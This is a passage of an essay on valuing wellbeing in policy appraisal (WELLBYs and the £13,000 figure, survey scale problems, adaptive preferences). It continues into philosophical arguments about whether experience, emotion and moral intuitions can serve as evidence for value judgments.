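The same guidance lists effects that can serve as outcome weights. Becoming unemployed lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points, on top of any harm from the lost wages. Going from moderate to mild loneliness raises it by about 0.7. A council could use these figures to choose between a scheme that finds jobs for four people and one that moves three people from moderate to mild loneliness. If finding a job undoes the harm of losing one, the first produces 4 × 0.46 = 1.84 WELLBYs a year and the second 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Wages aside, the loneliness scheme does more good, and the council did not have to choose the weights. But HM Treasury has high confidence only in the unemployment figure and considers the causal evidence on loneliness unclear.

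If every option aims only at wellbeing, officials can leave out the £13,000 value and compare costs per WELLBY. This shows which option is better value, though not whether any of them is worth funding. In one of the Treasury's illustrations, a £2,000 programme gains 0.63 WELLBYs per person and a £550 programme gains 0.55, so they cost about £3,200 and £1,000 per WELLBY.

The Treasury uses WELLBYs mainly for effects that have no established value. Where one exists, as for health, officials have to use it, and they must avoid counting a benefit twice. Some academics would go further and make life satisfaction the common measure for all government decisions. In the 2026 Green Book, the UK government defines social value as everything that affects people's wellbeing, and tells officials to express it in pounds where they can. This includes justice, security and the climate as well as health and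 wellbeing, so it is much broader than an answer to one survey question. A plan that produced many WELLBYs could still fail because it didn't meet ministers' objectives.

### Where the £13,000 comes from

MacLennan and Stead (2021), in *Wellbeing discussion paper*, explain how they arrived at the figure. The lower bound starts from the value that British officials put on a year of life in full health, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their life satisfaction at about 8. MacLennan and Stead assume that a year at 1 is no better or worse than being dead, so a healthy year is worth seven points:

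£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023 per WELLBY

The assumption about 1 is the weakest part. In a small British survey, the point of indifference was nearer 2, which would raise the value to £11,693. MacLennan and Stead thought 2 was too high, because many more people report scores of 2 or below than take their own lives. That is weak evidence, though, since someone at 2 may stay alive for their children or because they expect next year to be better.

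The upper bound comes from willingness to pay. In an experiment by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, 282 people each made ten choices between two options, and Fujiwara used the choices to estimate how income affects life satisfaction. The model is

life satisfaction = a + β × ln(income)

An extra pound then raises satisfaction by β ÷ income, so people would pay for small improvements at a rate of income ÷ β pounds per point. With β at 1.96 and average earnings of £30,673, the rate is about £15,600 per point, which MacLennan and Stead round up to £16,000. The central value of £13,000 is the midpoint of the two rounded bounds.

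Fujiwara originally estimated β at 1.25, on a scale from 1 to 7. MacLennan and Stead multiplied it by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of possible answers. Multiplying by 10/6, the ratio of the numbers of steps between answers, would have given about £14,700.

Evidence from lotteries gives a far higher value. A study of Swedish winners implies a β of 0.35 to 0.50, and at 0.35 a WELLBY would be worth around £80,000, more than the government's value for a whole year of life. MacLennan and Stead set this aside because the wins were large, the study looked at long-run effects, and people tend to react more strongly to losing money than to gaining it. They also wanted a value consistent with those the government already used. Consistency helps officials compare hospitals with parks, but it means the £13,000 figure can't count as independent support for the older values. The choice of β matters a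 great deal for cash programmes, because the less satisfaction money brings, the worse cash looks beside something like therapy.

One check compares WELLBY values with what people say they would pay. For sewage flooding inside a home, the wellbeing method gave a cost of £145,220, while a survey about avoiding floods gave £101,500. The wellbeing figure was also higher for the other two kinds of flood compared. HM Treasury suggests that this is partly because the wellbeing data came from people who had been flooded, whereas survey respondents were considering a hypothetical risk.

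The method still relies on a value judgment about how to add up different people's wellbeing. A rise from 3 to 4 counts for as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and MacLennan and Stead acknowledge that this gives no priority to people with low wellbeing. Under the arithmetic behind the lower bound, a year at 8 is worth seven WELLBYs and a year at 3 is worth two, so saving a contented person's life would count for more than three times as much as saving a miserable person's. Many people would reject that conclusion regardless of what the surveys found.

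### From a feeling to a number

All these calculations treat the answers as evenly spaced. Researchers can't directly observe the reporting function, which is the rule by which a person turns a feeling into a number. A 7 presumably means more satisfaction than a 6, but as Fabian et al. (2024) explain, the answers alone don't show whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 5 to 6.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in their 2019 paper *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that nearly every finding in the field is in doubt if researchers know only the order of the survey answers. Researchers could then assign the answers any set of increasing numbers, and they could reverse almost any result by choosing the right set.

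Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, work through one of Bond and Lang's examples. Between 1973 and 2006, an American survey asked people whether they were "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". As national income per person rose, the shares giving the top and bottom answers both fell. For each unit of log income (a rise of about 2.7 times), the "very happy" share fell by 0.0535 and the "not too happy" share by 0.0254. The change in average happiness is

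(top gap × change in "very happy" share) − (bottom gap × change in "not too happy" share)

If the answers score 1, 2 and 3, both gaps are 1 and the result is −0.0535 + 0.0254 = −0.028, so growth seems to make Americans slightly less happy. Now suppose that the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is three times as large as the step above it. The result becomes −0.0535 + 3 × 0.0254 = +0.023, and growth seems to make them happier. The sign changes when the bottom gap is 2.11 times the top one. (The original estimate could easily be due to chance, and Kaiser and Vendrik found no spacing that produced a statistically significant positive effect.)

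If a policy raises the share of people at or above every point on the scale, average satisfaction rises however the answers are spaced. The American result depended on the spacing because growth moved some people up from the bottom answer and others down from the top.

Bond and Lang also argue that people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. In principle, a policy could make everyone who answers "pretty happy" less happy without changing anyone's answer. Kaiser and Vendrik regard reversals that depend on such hidden differences as highly speculative.

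### How much stretching it takes

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how uneven the steps between answers are, and how uneven they would have to be to overturn published results. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The participants then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had considered the answers to be. The sliders started in random positions so the screen wouldn't suggest equal steps.

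Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers by its largest possible value. The score is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap makes up the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average score was 0.17, after adjusting for people who did not bother to move the sliders far enough and for those who said they had meant the gaps to be equal. About 36 percent said they had meant equal gaps, and very few people scored above 0.5.

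Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but sliders left in their random starting positions would give a score of only about 0.3. Results from other methods are somewhat reassuring. For instance, when people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, the unevenness was about 0.14.

They then collected the data behind 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with 28,522 estimates. Stretching the scale by a plausible amount (0.15 to 0.20) could reverse the sign of about 25 percent of the estimates, and unlimited stretching could reverse about 60 percent. Bond and Lang's "almost any" therefore looks too strong for simple respacing, though these tests leave out differences among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur think these differences matter little, because measuring life satisfaction in whole numbers and on a continuous scale gave nearly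 identical results.

The 25 percent is also a worst case, because an estimate counts as reversible if any one of the permitted spacings reverses it, whether or not people use that spacing. Individuals' departures from equal steps seemed to follow no common pattern, so many of them should cancel out in an average. Most of the estimates were for control variables that the papers never printed. Plausible stretching reversed almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers discussed, but it made about 85 percent of the borderline results (p-values between 0.01 and 0.05) lose their significance.

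Critics who reject wellbeing research on these grounds would have to reject a lot of other economics. In the top five journals, unlimited stretching could reverse 41 percent of wellbeing estimates, compared with 58 percent for trust and 56 percent for attitudes to risk.

The results on trade-offs are less encouraging for judging plans. Kaiser and Lepinteur looked at papers that estimated the effects of both unemployment and income, and found that the average ratio of the two effects ranged from −2 to −5 under plausible stretching. The range is narrower in American data on 1.2 million people. There, the ordinary method implies that it would take $226,000 a year to make up for the misery of unemployment at the median income of $54,000, and plausible stretching gives figures from $186,000 to $312,000.

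An appraisal in WELLBYs weighs one outcome against another, so it depends on ratios like these. The council's job scheme would overtake the loneliness scheme if the effect of unemployment were 14 percent larger relative to that of loneliness. Plausible stretching moved the American ratio of unemployment to income by up to 16 percent. The surveys therefore give good evidence that unemployment and loneliness are both bad for people, but much weaker evidence about which scheme the council should fund.

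### Different people, different scales

Even if each person treated every point on the scale as an equal step, one person's steps could be larger than another's. Suppose Ana only gives scores from 4 to 8, while Ben uses the whole scale. The same improvement in their lives might raise Ana's score by half a point and Ben's by a whole point, so a policy that helped people like Ana would look half as good as one that helped people like Ben equally. HM Treasury notes that studies of wellbeing usually assume a one-point change means the same for everybody.

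The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* presents expert reviews of a correction that Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper and colleagues proposed. They ask everyone to rate the same things, such as an image or a short description of somebody's life. Since the thing is the same for everyone, differences in the ratings should reflect how people use the scale. Suppose two images have average ratings of 40 and 80 out of 100, but Ana rates them 50 and 70. Her range is half the usual one, and the formula that fits both answers is

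Ana's rating = 30 + 0.5 × common rating

If she rates her life satisfaction at 65, her score on the common scale is (65 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 70.

The correction assumes that Ana uses the scale the same way when rating images as when rating her life. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite some evidence from Benjamin and colleagues that scale use is a stable personal habit. Caspar Kaiser, one of the reviewers, called the correction a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* also reports doubts about how well the correction works with only two calibration questions and a short scale. The Unjournal says the correction changes some comparisons between groups, so charity rankings based on WELLBYs could be biased without it.

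A lottery solves part of the problem, because people like Ana and Ben should be equally common in the treatment and control groups. But it doesn't help if the policy changes how people use the scale. For example, a training scheme might introduce participants to people with much better jobs. If participants then take 10 to mean a better life than it meant to them before, their scores could fall while their lives improve.

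Memories offer one way to detect such rescaling. Suppose someone gave a 6 five years ago and gives a 6 today, but now rates life five years ago at 5. On today's scale, their life has improved by a point. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik use this kind of reasoning to argue that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although their reported scores barely moved. But people may misremember how they felt. An earlier study by Prati and Senik found that happy people tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved, and unhappy people how much theirs have got worse. A gap between the old answer and the new memory could therefore come from a changed scale or a faulty memory.

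### Satisfied with too little

Suppose a woman's life satisfaction falls from 8 to 5 after an accident leaves her unable to walk, and two years later it is back at 7. She may feel better because she has found work she can do and people she likes, or she may feel no better and now mean something different by 7. Better surveys could in principle distinguish these cases. But she may be sincerely satisfied because she has given up wanting things that she would still want if she thought she could have them. In that case her 7 is accurate, but satisfaction may be the wrong thing to measure.

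The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised this doubt about any theory that judges lives by how satisfied people feel. Sen argued that people who are poor or oppressed for long enough may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and a measure of satisfaction will then understate how badly off they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows in India were generally the more deprived group. The survey asked about health, not life satisfaction, but a habit of not complaining could affect answers to both kinds of question.

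The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives another Indian example in *Women and Human Development*. Severely malnourished women in a village without reliable clean water felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust. A programme like that could easily lower life satisfaction at first. This would appear as a loss in an appraisal that uses WELLBYs, but Nussbaum would say the women had begun to see their lives more clearly.

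Defenders of life satisfaction as a measure can reply that people do not get used to everything. HM Treasury's summary of the evidence says that people adapt to many changes, including divorce and a need for regular medical treatment. But the unemployed stay dissatisfied for as long as they are out of work, and people don't seem to get used to noise or disagreeable working conditions. Research on German households by the economist Andrew Clark and colleagues found little sign that people adapt to poverty either. So Sen's objection does not show that the measure misses deprivation in general. It is strongest for people who have never known anything better, and studies that follow people before and after a change provide little evidence about them.

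Another reply is that judging plans by people's capabilities gives officials too much power. Sen and Nussbaum would judge a society by these capabilities, which are what people are really able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. Somebody then has to decide which capabilities matter and how much. Nussbaum lists ten and says governments should bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. This avoids some of the weighing, but a government that can't provide all ten at once still has to choose. A woman who is content with her life might also ask why a philosopher's list should count for more than her own opinion of her life.

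The philosopher L. W. Sumner takes a position between the two. He holds that people's satisfaction with their lives determines their welfare only if they are well informed and have formed their values freely. That would explain what was wrong with counting the villagers' earlier contentment. It also means that a score of 7 does not establish a person's welfare by itself, because officials would need to know how the person came to be satisfied, which the survey does not record.

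### Choosing against happiness

Sen's examples involve people with few choices, but people with many choices also seem to want things besides their own satisfaction. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options to people and asked them both questions in the title. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left time for only six.

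About 83 percent of the time, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier or more satisfied. The exceptions followed a pattern, with some people saying they would take a higher salary even though they expected to be happier with more sleep. Their expected sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness also helped to explain what they said they would choose, even after the researchers accounted for how happy they expected to be.

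Defenders of wellbeing measures usually answer evidence from choices by arguing that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. That applies to someone who takes the long-hours job expecting to enjoy it, but not to these people, who chose against their own predictions. A defender could still say that the choices were hypothetical, and that people might choose the sleep if the job offer were real. The choices also matched predicted life satisfaction more closely than predicted happiness, which is some support for using life satisfaction as the measure.

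The family's happiness is the easiest exception for a defender to explain. Somebody who gives up sleep to pay for a daughter's education loses some satisfaction, but the daughter may gain more, and a sum of WELLBYs includes her gain. Status is harder to explain, though a defender might be glad to leave it out, since one person's rise in status is often another's fall. Purpose and control are the hardest, because a person may want to run their own life even if it makes them less satisfied, and judging plans by satisfaction alone means treating that preference as a mistake. It may be a mistake, but a survey of life satisfaction can't show that, because the disagreement is about whether satisfaction is all that matters.

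## Whether experience can be evidence for a value judgment

Suppose somebody takes a better-paid job that leaves less time for sleep, and after five years feels either that the work was worth the exhaustion or that the years were wasted. That feeling could be evidence about what is worth having, or only a fact about that person.

### Weber on ultimate values

In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that no fact could settle a question about ultimate values. Doctors take for granted that they should preserve life and reduce suffering. Medical research can show them how to do both, but not whether a dying patient's life is still worth living.

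Weber compared ultimate values to warring gods. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus tells people not to resist evil, while under a rival ethic, anyone who fails to resist evil shares the blame for it. No experiment could refute either view, so each person has to choose between them.

On this view, researchers can still supply everything in the weighted sum except the weights. They can identify the means to an end and the side effects of those means, and work out which ultimate values a political position is consistent with. Weber thought a teacher's first task was to make students face facts that are inconvenient for their own party.

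Anderson argues that the inconvenient facts undermine this view, because a fact can be inconvenient for a value judgment only if it counts against it. Weber has a partial answer, since party opinions include beliefs about means, and facts can count against those. Anderson's point about religion is harder to answer. Weber thought believers could accept scientific explanations of supposed miracles without being disloyal to their faith. Anderson replies that religious values get their authority from factual claims, such as divine creation and revelation, so evidence against those claims weakens the values too. This shows that some ultimate values depend on facts. But an atheist may value forgiveness as much as a Christian does, and disproving a miracle would give the atheist no reason to value forgiveness less.

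### Harman's comparison with physics

In *Ethics and observation*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1977) gave a more precise, five-step argument that moral judgments lack the support that observation gives to science.

1. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton."
2. This thought supports the physicist's theory only if a real proton helps explain why the physicist had it. If training and expectations explained the thought equally well, it would be no evidence of a proton.
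3. Somebody turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and thinks that what they are doing is wrong.
4. To explain this thought, we need to mention the children, the cat, the fire and the onlooker's moral outlook. We don't seem to need the further assumption that the act really is wrong.
5. The thought is therefore evidence about the onlooker, and not about right and wrong.

Harman grants that the onlooker can see that the act is wrong without working it out. What people see depends on the moral views they already hold, but what physicists see also depends on their theories. The two kinds of observation differ in what explains them. Harvard University's *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, distinguishes what the onlooker thinks from the fact that the onlooker thinks it. The principle that needless suffering is wrong may explain why the act was wrong, but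 it does not seem to explain why anybody thought so.

Harman argues that even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, the explanation would be their belief that it was wrong, whether or not that belief was true. Observations can support mathematics, although nobody can see the number 12, because physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe. Harman finds no observation that we need a moral principle to explain in the same way.

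Harman concludes only that we should take seriously the possibility that nothing is right or wrong. He admits that requiring every hypothesis to help explain an observation is too strict. We have evidence about the average American, for example, even though nobody cites the average American to explain what a particular American does. But an average is calculated from facts about individuals, so anyone who defends moral facts in this way has to say which ordinary facts make an act wrong.

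### Quine and moral observation

The American philosopher W. V. Quine reached a similar view in an essay published in 1978. *Quine on Ethics* (Alican 2021) quotes and defends its main passage. Quine argued that a scientist can test a prediction against nature, but people can judge an act only by their own moral standards. He concluded that science has some claim to truth as correspondence (its statements match the world), whereas ethics has only coherence (its statements fit with one another).

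Quine's colleague Morton White thought that feelings could test ethical beliefs as sensations test scientific ones. *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) explains the comparison. A chemist who predicts that litmus paper will look red, and sees green, has to give up one of the beliefs behind the prediction or distrust the observation. Similarly, a woman who has ended a pregnancy may believe that taking a human life is wrong and that a fetus is a human being, but feel that she has done nothing wrong. In White's view, she can revise either belief or decide that the feeling is mistaken.

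Quine replied that feelings lack the public agreement that makes observation useful. Almost everybody who looks out of the window will agree about whether it is raining. Everybody might also say "That's outrageous" when they see a man beat a disabled person. But people say the same about many other acts, and their verdict on those acts depends on information that some witnesses don't have.

Sinclair points out that Quine later accepted that all observations depend partly on background beliefs, which makes this a difference of degree. Sinclair suggests that "That's bad" is about as basic as "It's raining", because children can learn much of its use from simple examples with their parents' help. But agreement about when to say "That's bad" would not answer Harman, because children in a society that condemned left-handedness could learn to say it whenever somebody wrote with the left hand, and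 they would agree almost perfectly. Sinclair also doubts that feelings of obligation can be the independent check White wanted, because they depend too much on other beliefs. Sinclair instead treats them as something a person's moral beliefs should cohere with, which is closer to Quine's position than to White's.

### Sturgeon's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman by arguing that moral facts do explain things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), his test was that if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false.

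The children acted wrongly because they were being pointlessly cruel. If they had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the onlooker would not have condemned them, so the wrongness passes the test. Sturgeon makes the same argument about Hitler, who would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) gives another of Sturgeon's examples. Slavery in North America was much worse than earlier slavery in Latin America, which helps explain why strong opposition to such an old institution arose when and where it did.

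A useful way to check anyone's moral judgment is to change the facts and see whether the judgment changes. The judgment of someone who hates children, and assumes they are up to no good whenever they enjoy themselves, fails this test, because that person would have condemned them for stroking the cat too. The verdict is therefore no evidence about what the children did.

Harman may instead have been asking whether the onlooker would still have condemned the children if they had done exactly what they did but cruelty were not wrong. Sturgeon grants that the onlooker would, but replies that physics has the same problem. If physicists were so badly mistaken that vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, they would still look at the trails and think they saw protons.

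Another objection is that ordinary facts already explain everything moral facts are supposed to explain. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of Alice, who keeps her word when it is hard, and Charles, who concludes that she is good. Her keeping her word already explains Charles's belief, so her goodness seems to add nothing. Sturgeon replies, in the case of Hitler, that having the beliefs and desires he did is what made Hitler depraved, so an explanation that cites them doesn't compete with one that cites his depravity.

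Sturgeon's reply is a good answer to the claim that moral facts could never explain anything. It is much less useful for testing a moral principle, because applying the test requires assuming the principle. For example, the judgment of people who condemn left-handedness would pass as easily as the onlooker's, since they could say that if a boy had not been doing wrong, he would have been using his right hand, and they would not have condemned him.

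The comparison with physics is also weaker for ordinary disagreements than for wholesale error. Physicists who disagree about what causes a trail can look for something to measure that their theories predict differently, such as how far a magnet bends the trail. If people agree about everything that happened to the cat but disagree about whether cruelty to animals matters, they need a comparable test.

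### Emotions as evidence

Anderson proposes emotional experience as evidence for value judgments. Millions of dedicated Communists in Eastern Europe lost their faith when they found out what living under Communism was like. Most people also abandon some of the values they held as teenagers. Anderson describes both as cases of people learning from experience that their values were mistaken, and does not rely on any particular theory of what value judgments mean.

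To count as evidence, Anderson says, a state of mind has to meet three conditions:

- It has content, which means that it represents the world as being a certain way.
- It is independent of the judgment it is supposed to support.
- The facts can correct it.

Anderson imagines Diane, who goes into politics looking forward to the challenge and the power. Once elected, she finds the backbiting dispiriting, feels compromised by what she has to do to raise money, and finds her legislative victories hollow.

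Her feelings have content, because feeling that a victory is hollow means seeing it as achieving little. They are also independent of her earlier judgment, since she wanted this career and expected to enjoy it. If she had enjoyed it as much as she expected, one might suspect that the expectation had produced the enjoyment. An unwelcome surprise is harder to explain that way, and in this respect it resembles a failed prediction.

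Evidence can also show that Diane is mistaken. Her ally Sharon argues that the victory looks symbolic but has changed the terms of the debate. If Sharon is right, Diane is disappointed because she is taking too narrow a view, and both of them can find out over the next few years whether the debate has changed.

Anderson accepts that emotions can mislead. Depression or drugs can dull them, and some persist, like optical illusions, after a person knows they are mistaken. But ignoring emotions altogether would mean telling Diane to persevere in politics because she once judged it worthwhile, which Anderson calls dogmatism.

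Diane has learned something only about the value of a political career for her. A colleague who enjoys a fight might find the same job deeply worthwhile, and both could be right.

### A study of divorce

Anderson shows how this could work in research by examining *Separating Together* (1997), a study of divorced families by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. Defenders of the traditional family see divorce as breaking up a family and harming the children. The researchers were feminists and were at first unsure what to think of divorce, because it might free women from oppressive marriages or it might let husbands leave at their wives' expense.

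A traditionalist would naturally compare divorced families with married ones and look for harm. Stewart's team thought this was like judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them, because divorcing couples were already in trouble. Even couples matched on how much they fight may differ in whether they think their problems justify a divorce. The team also objected, based on its values, that a study designed to find harm would be unlikely to find benefits.

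The team's values influenced its choices at several stages, but each choice left the answer open.

| What the team chose to do | What it could still have found |
|---|---|
| Ask how people differ in their responses to divorce | Nearly everybody responds in the same way |
| Treat divorce as a possible opportunity for growth as well as a loss | Loss without growth |
| Follow families over time | No recovery |
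| Ask people how they felt about the changes in their lives | Mostly regret |

About 70 percent of the women judged that their personalities had improved since the divorce. Other researchers had found that divorce left women financially worse off, and many women in this study agreed that their incomes had fallen. They were still pleased with the change because they now controlled the money they had. A study of income alone would have found only a loss.

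The team also looked for differences that an average could hide. Overall, children who were good at seeing other people's points of view coped no better or worse than other children. But they coped better if their parents had fought a lot, perhaps because they could understand why the marriage had ended. They coped worse if their parents had rarely fought, and the researchers suggest that the divorce confused them.

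### The rule against predetermined conclusions

Anderson allows values to guide research as long as they do not drive it to a predetermined conclusion, because a study that could only confirm its own hypothesis does not test it. Researchers who study the genetic causes of cancer will learn little about diet, but this is harmless if everyone remembers the study's limits.

The psychologist Judith Wallerstein, who thought divorce scarred children for life, described it as a "trauma" and a "loss". Anderson does not object to these words, although they condemn as well as describe. Wallerstein's mistake was to study people from a clinic, where those who were coping badly would be overrepresented. In a fair sample, the losses might have been small. Stewart's team instead found families through court divorce records. More mothers than fathers agreed to take part, so the team analysed the two groups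 separately.

Researchers can also bias a study by choosing when to stop investigating. The team was unhappy to find that regular visits from their fathers seemed to harm some children, so it looked further and found that the harm occurred where the parents were still fighting, since each visit led to another argument. The researchers then decided to examine findings they liked just as hard. One was that divorced mothers did better if they worked full-time. On a second look, this was true of mothers who had worked before the divorce, but those who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job afterwards.

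These precautions make it less likely that the team found only what it wanted, but they don't establish what divorce caused. Like Cook County's survey, the 70 percent figure has no comparison group. Some women who stayed married would presumably also say that their personalities had improved over the same years, and people who have made a painful decision have a motive to think well of the result. The team had good reasons to distrust the usual comparison with married couples, but rejecting it doesn't show what would have happened without the divorces. The team also tested many combinations of variables, so some of the patterns it found may be due to chance. Anderson reports that many of these combinations showed nothing, which suggests the team was honest but is also what one would expect from a wide search.

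### Whether the study reached final values

Most of these findings are about how divorce affects people's wellbeing, so Weber could accept them as facts about means. Anderson claims they show more than that. Many traditionalists think parents should have firm authority over their children because that is how a family ought to be, whatever its effects. The team found that after a divorce, mothers did better if they consulted their children more, and the children did no worse. By itself, this shows only that following the traditional ideal can leave divorced mothers worse off.

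But one mother said the ideal no longer made sense to her. She thought family life needed a partner to share its adventures, and without a husband she had drawn her children further into that role, while taking care not to treat them as adults. Anderson takes this as evidence that firm authority was not valuable for its own sake in her situation. Something can be valuable for its own sake in some circumstances and not in others, so experience of new circumstances can count against the judgment that it is valuable in them.

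An instrumentalist could reply that the mother kept the same end, a shared family life, and found a better means to it. Diane might likewise have wanted satisfaction and integrity all along and discovered that politics gave her neither. The instrumentalist can always reply this way. But if Diane later found that a life arranged around her own satisfaction felt empty, the instrumentalist would have to name a still deeper end that she had really wanted. If no experience could ever count as a change of ends, the theory explains every case only by attributing ends to people after the fact.

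Emotions may still reveal only what a person cares about. Anderson says that emotions present things as important to what a person cares about, but can also make the person question those concerns. In one of her examples, Zina loves John until daily contact with his petty scheming fills her with contempt. This may show that he does not deserve her love, or only that she cared about honesty more than she had realized. Harman would say that her character and John's behaviour completely explain the contempt. Anderson's argument shows that it would be unreasonable for Zina to ignore her contempt, but not that the contempt detects a fact about what John deserves, which someone with different concerns would be mistaken to deny.

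The third condition also gives less protection than it seems to. If a man is disgusted by interracial marriage because he thinks the children will be unhealthy, a doctor can correct him. But if he has no false beliefs about such marriages and is still disgusted, no further fact about them will correct his disgust, and it would seem to qualify as evidence. Anderson could answer that the man is ignoring what these marriages are like for the people in them. But that counts against his disgust only if their experience ought to matter to him, and he may not accept that it should.

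Nussbaum's malnourished villagers, whose anger began only with a government programme, present the opposite difficulty. Anderson can treat their earlier calm as uninformed. But someone who thought the programme had merely taught them to be angry would need a reason beyond the anger itself to trust the later feeling over the earlier one.

### People who are absent or in conflict

This kind of evidence is strongest when people judge their own lives, as Diane and most of the women in the divorce study did. Anderson defends using their answers because she thinks people have special, though not infallible, authority about their own wellbeing. Many plans affect people who cannot report anything yet, but we can learn from people alive today that floods are frightening and hunger is miserable, and reasonably expect the same to be true for people born in a hundred years.

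How much their misery should count is a separate question. If officials discounted wellbeing by 1.5 percent a year, a point of life satisfaction a century from now would count for about 23 percent of a point today. No experience of a flood, now or then, could show whether 23 percent is too little. Present people's concern for their descendants is real, but the people who feel it are also the ones who would pay, and those who would benefit have no feelings yet to weigh against it.

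Justice between groups raises a similar problem even when everybody is alive to answer. Suppose a city moves a bus route from one neighbourhood to another. Residents of the first are angry at losing it, and residents of the second had been angry for years at not having one. Some of the anger may rest on mistakes about how many people used the bus or who paid for it, which facts can correct. Each side might also learn from the other what it is like to walk two miles to work. If both sides are still angry once they are fully informed, each group's anger is good evidence of what the bus means to that group, but neither group has had an experience of what a fair division between them would be.

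## Moral intuitions treated as data

A resident who uses neither bus route may still have a moral intuition that the city should run the bus where people have the longest walk to work. Many philosophers fit a moral theory to intuitions about cases like this, much as scientists fit a curve to measurements. If Harman is right, there may be no moral facts for these intuitions to reflect, and even if there are, the intuitions could be misleading.

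### Noise and shared bias

A simple model of a reading is

reading = truth + shared bias + noise

Averaging many people's ratings reduces noise, which is random error, but not shared bias, which is error in the same direction. Suppose breaking a certain promise to a foreigner really deserves a 5 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 10. Everyone in the survey grew up thinking promises to foreigners matter less, which lowers their ratings by one point. Ratings also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the average of n people's ratings has a standard error of 1.5/√n.

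| People asked | Standard error | Range that contains the average about 95 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 7 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 3.4 to 4.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.03 | 3.94 to 4.06 |

If the right answer is 5 and the ratings have a bias of −1, a bigger survey gives a more precise estimate of 4. Disagreement among the respondents shows how much noise there is, but the ratings alone can't reveal the bias, because a truth of 4 with no bias would produce the same ratings.

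Comparing two cases removes a bias only if it affects both equally. If people judge broken promises to foreigners too leniently, the leniency cancels out when they compare two such promises. When they compare a broken promise to a foreigner with one to a neighbour, the leniency makes nationality seem to matter morally.

### Fitting a theory to the readings

In a philosophy dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future, Beckstead (2013) argues that moral philosophers face the same problem as scientists who fit curves to imperfect measurements. A curve that passes through every point fits the measurement errors too, so it usually predicts badly, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

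Suppose the wrongness of breaking a promise is one point per person let down, and each of someone's four intuitions about it is half a point too high or too low. The table compares the best-fitting straight line with a cubic curve that passes through all four.

| People let down | Truth | Intuition | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
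| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | none yet | 4.5 | −2.5 |

The straight line is closer to the truth than the cubic curve in every case, even though it matches none of the four intuitions. The cubic curve matches all four, but it implies that letting down five people is a good deed.

A moral theory can overfit by adding an exception for each case where it conflicts with intuition. The doctrine of double effect says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Some philosophers have proposed more complicated principles that match intuitions better. Beckstead thinks that if someone is torn between the doctrine and a more complicated principle, and already values simplicity, they should move towards the doctrine when they learn that intuitions contain more error than they expected.

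This reasoning depends on the pattern of the truth and the kind of errors in the intuitions. If the wrongness of breaking promises really rose in steps, the straight line would be the worse theory, and four readings couldn't show which was right. Beckstead doesn't claim that moral truth is simple, and notes that some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, doubt that simplicity is a good guide in ethics. Choosing a simpler theory also doesn't correct a bias that all the intuitions share. If all four were two points higher, the straight line would be two points higher too.

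How much several intuitions count against a theory depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose somebody is 90 percent confident in a theory and then has an intuition that contradicts it, of a kind that is right 60 percent of the time. That intuition is 1.5 times as likely if the theory is wrong about the case as if it is right, so the odds on the theory fall from 9:1 to 6:1, or about 86 percent. Five such intuitions with independent errors would cut confidence to 54 percent. But if all five are variations on one story and share one source of error, they count as one intuition, and confidence stays at 86 percent.

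Beckstead applies this to the view that only pleasant experience makes a life go well. Some philosophers reject that view mainly because they would not want to spend their lives in a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. Inventing more versions of the machine adds little evidence, because anything that distorts the first judgment probably distorts the rest.

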